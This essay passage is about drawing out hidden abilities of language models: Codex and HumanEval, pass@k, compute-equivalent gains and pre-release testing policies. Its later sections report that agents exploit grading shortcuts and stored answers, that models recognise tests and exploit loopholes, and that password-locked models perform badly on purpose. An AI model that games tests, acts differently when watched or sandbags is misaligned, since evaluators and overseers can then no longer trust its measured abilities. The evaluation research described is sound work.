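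Users' enthusiasm may have persuaded OpenAI to build a product, but it can't have given the company the idea of training on code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that they collected Codex's training data in May 2020, the month of Altman's demonstration and two months before Shameem's post. They say the idea came from early tests in which GPT-3 wrote simple Python functions from short descriptions, which led them to hypothesise that a specialised model could excel at coding.

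To measure the result, they wrote HumanEval, the set of 164 problems that OpenAI later used in its GPT-4 forecast. A program counts as correct if it passes automatic checks.

| Model | Parameters | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 12 billion | 0% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7% |

GPT-J is an open model whose training text was about 8% GitHub code. Codex-S is Codex after further training on correct, self-contained functions.

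OpenAI saw from GPT-3's crude programs that programming was a skill worth training. Chen and colleagues then trained Codex on 100 billion tokens of code, a third as many tokens as GPT-3 was pretrained on. They were surprised to find that starting from a pretrained GPT model gave no better results than starting without one, though training went faster. Most of Codex's skill must therefore have come from the new training rather than from an ability GPT-3 already had.

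Once the team chose the method, progress became fairly predictable. Codex's loss on unseen Python code followed a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.13, so a model ten times as large had a loss about 26% lower. The share of problems solved also rose smoothly with size.

The same paper contains a second discovery, which did concern what a finished model could already do. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex produced at least one correct program for 70.2% of them, up from 28.8% with one attempt. Chen and colleagues called this "surprisingly effective". If c of n sampled programs are correct, the chance that a random choice of k of them includes a correct one is

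pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k wrong programs) / (number of ways to choose any k programs)

If 2 of 200 programs work, the formula gives 1% for k = 1, and a tester would probably conclude that the problem was too hard. For k = 100 it gives 1 − (100 × 99) / (200 × 199), or about 75%.

Someone still has to pick out the correct program. Codex-S solved 44.5% of the problems when the team chose the program to which it gave the highest average log-probability per token, and 77.5% when the team used the automatic checks to choose. So one model, with its parameters fixed, scored about 38%, 45% or 78% on the same problems, depending on how the testers used it.

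### Gains expressed as training computation

Scores like these are hard to compare across tests, because ten points may be a small gain on one and a very large gain on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It tells how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement:

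1. Take a model trained with computation C and measure its score.
2. Add the technique, such as a prompt or a tool, and measure the new score.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the new score.
4. The gain is C′ / C.

Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters solved 9.6% of the school word problems in GSM8K when it answered directly and 29.9% when chain-of-thought prompting led it to write out its steps. The version with 540 billion parameters solved 17.9% when it answered directly. Both versions trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much computation to train. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore raised the smaller model's score more than that extra computation would have.

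Nine is a lower limit because the smaller model did much better than the larger one. For some other techniques, Davidson and colleagues extend a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of computation. Doing that for PaLM gives a gain of about 200, but a line through two points is weak evidence.

Here are some of their other estimates, with the cost of any extra training as a share of the original training and the cost of running the model as a multiple of the usual cost:

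| Technique | Tested on | Gain | Extra training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE | over 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | GSM8K | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Facts, arithmetic and dates | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT's training | Raters' preferences | over 3,900 | 0.3% | unchanged |

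Most of the techniques studied gave a gain above 5. Extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so people who could not afford to train GPT-3 could still improve a similar model.

These single-number estimates call for some caution, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They ran no experiments and relied on published results, and researchers tend to choose tests that favor their own technique. The figure for InstructGPT is based on the same preferences OpenAI trained it to satisfy, and that training gave no gain on many standard language tests. The largest version of PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, which exaggerates the gain from chain of thought. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, they got smaller gains.

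A huge gain can also mean that more computation barely improves results on that test. For one method on competition mathematics, the straight-line calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million, which the researchers considered implausible. And if a model can't do a task at all without a tool, such as running an experiment with laboratory equipment, no amount of computation would make up for the missing tool, so the measure has no meaning.

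The gain from a technique is hard to foresee mainly because it depends on the model. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM did slightly worse on GSM8K when it wrote out its steps, while the same prompt improved the 62-billion-parameter model as much as using at least nine times the computation would have. A developer therefore can't measure a technique once on a small model and assume the same gain on a large one. Larger models often benefit more, so techniques that failed before may become useful with each new generation.

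### How much the set-up of a test matters

The way a model is tested still matters for newer models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academics report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" unless it also describes how the testers tried to bring the ability out. It reports that Apollo Research observed in 2024 that models which fail without examples or tools often succeed with better support, and that the UK's AI Security Institute treats any one result as a snapshot. The audit adds that academic papers have a further gap between reported and actual abilities, because publication takes time and researchers may lack access to the strongest set-up. Limited testing and this gap may therefore both lead readers of published scores to underestimate a model.

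The size of the gap varies a lot. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, compared versions of GPT-4 in 2024 and found that OpenAI's later fine-tuning had raised agents' success rate on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's own attempts to improve the agents added only about 8 points, which might have been due to chance. By late 2025, models using fairly simple tools fixed software bugs nearly as well as Apollo Research had forecast for models using the best tools available. Good tools may matter less once developers have trained a model to work without them.

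A test can also overstate a model's ability. Agents work with files and programs, where they may find a shortcut to a good score, such as a stored copy of the answers or a weakness in the grading program. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found that such failures depend more on which shortcuts the test leaves open than on the subject or difficulty of the task alone. Replacing the questions may leave the same shortcut in place, and a stronger agent may find one that weaker agents missed. The study recommends checking the test again whenever the tasks, the agent, the surrounding software or the scoring changes. A newer model's higher score could therefore mean that it is better at the task or better at cheating, and somebody has to read the records of what it did to tell which.

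### Testing before release

A model's score, if legitimate, is a lower bound on its ability, because a better prompt might raise it. This matters little for a translation test but a great deal when a company wants to know whether its model could help somebody break into computer systems. Amodei raised this worry in the same 2023 talk, saying that he could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks "and not even know that I've made that". Ganguli and colleagues had described the same problem a year earlier.

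In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak notes that the chain-of-thought paper came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and infers that reliable testing before release may be impossible. The delay was shorter than that, since players of AI Dungeon had found the effect by July 2020, but that was still after GPT-3's release.

Davidson and colleagues recommend three precautions. The first is to test with the best techniques available, because outsiders will use them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise calls for tests with the best available supporting software and, if necessary, a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

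Another precaution is to leave a margin by starting protective measures before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached if it passed half of the tasks. The low pass mark is reasonable because a model with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

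Margins can't cover everything, so developers also repeat the tests. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a new assessment when a model had four times the effective computation (training computation adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The second condition is needed because a discovery that helps as much as chain of thought did on word problems improves performance more than a fourfold increase in computation does. Such a discovery can also come suddenly, without a training run that would trigger an assessment.

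The third recommendation is for developers to monitor how people use a model after release and restrict it if they find something dangerous. This could have worked in 2020, because AI Dungeon ran on OpenAI's service and the players' arithmetic lessons passed through it, though someone would have had to notice them among many adventure stories. It doesn't work when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model privately and the developer can't withdraw it.

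It is still uncertain how well these three precautions work. In May 2024 the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, written with contributions from 75 experts, warned that the abilities of general-purpose AI are "difficult to estimate reliably and define precisely". The February 2026 edition, now titled the *International AI Safety Report*, warns that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. All three precautions depend on testers seeing a model's ordinary behaviour, which they do not see if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

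### Whether late discoveries are becoming rarer

Some people would reply that GPT-3 is a misleading example. In 2020 hardly anyone had practice drawing abilities out of large language models, and OpenAI's team tried a few wordings for each task. Developers now look for abilities deliberately. They give their models tools and many attempts, and they train them to reason in steps, so users don't have to discover that technique themselves. Reinforcement learning automates part of this search by rewarding whatever methods lead to correct answers. Davidson and colleagues themselves suspected that some techniques, such as taking the most common of many answers, were obvious gains that developers could make only once.

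Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities give this reply some support. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations, without the password, often restored the full ability. This suggests that testers who know what to look for have a good chance of finding an ability that is present.

But recovering a hidden ability can depend on the method. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues hid abilities more thoroughly. Better prompts still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did on a programming task. Testers who had relied on prompts would have reported that the model couldn't program. Outside testers can often use only prompts, because the developer keeps the parameters private. We can also learn little from these experiments about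 abilities nobody has thought of, since the researchers had hidden the ability themselves and knew what to test.

The history since 2023 is also mixed. Davidson and colleagues predicted that cheap techniques would keep improving models, and within a year OpenAI's o1 showed how much reasoning ability further training could add. However, OpenAI found this through a large research programme rather than learning it from an outsider, and a developer is likely to be the first to know about late gains of this kind.

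A one-line prompt that triples a leading model's score on a common test is probably a rare find by now. Such prompts are easy to try, companies compete for those scores, and far more people use the models than in 2020. This reasoning is weaker for long tasks with many tools or several cooperating agents, where each attempt is expensive and there are too many possible arrangements to try them all. Davidson and colleagues couldn't tell how large the combined gain from several techniques would be, because hardly anyone had measured it. They suspected diminishing returns but knew of no limit to the total gain.
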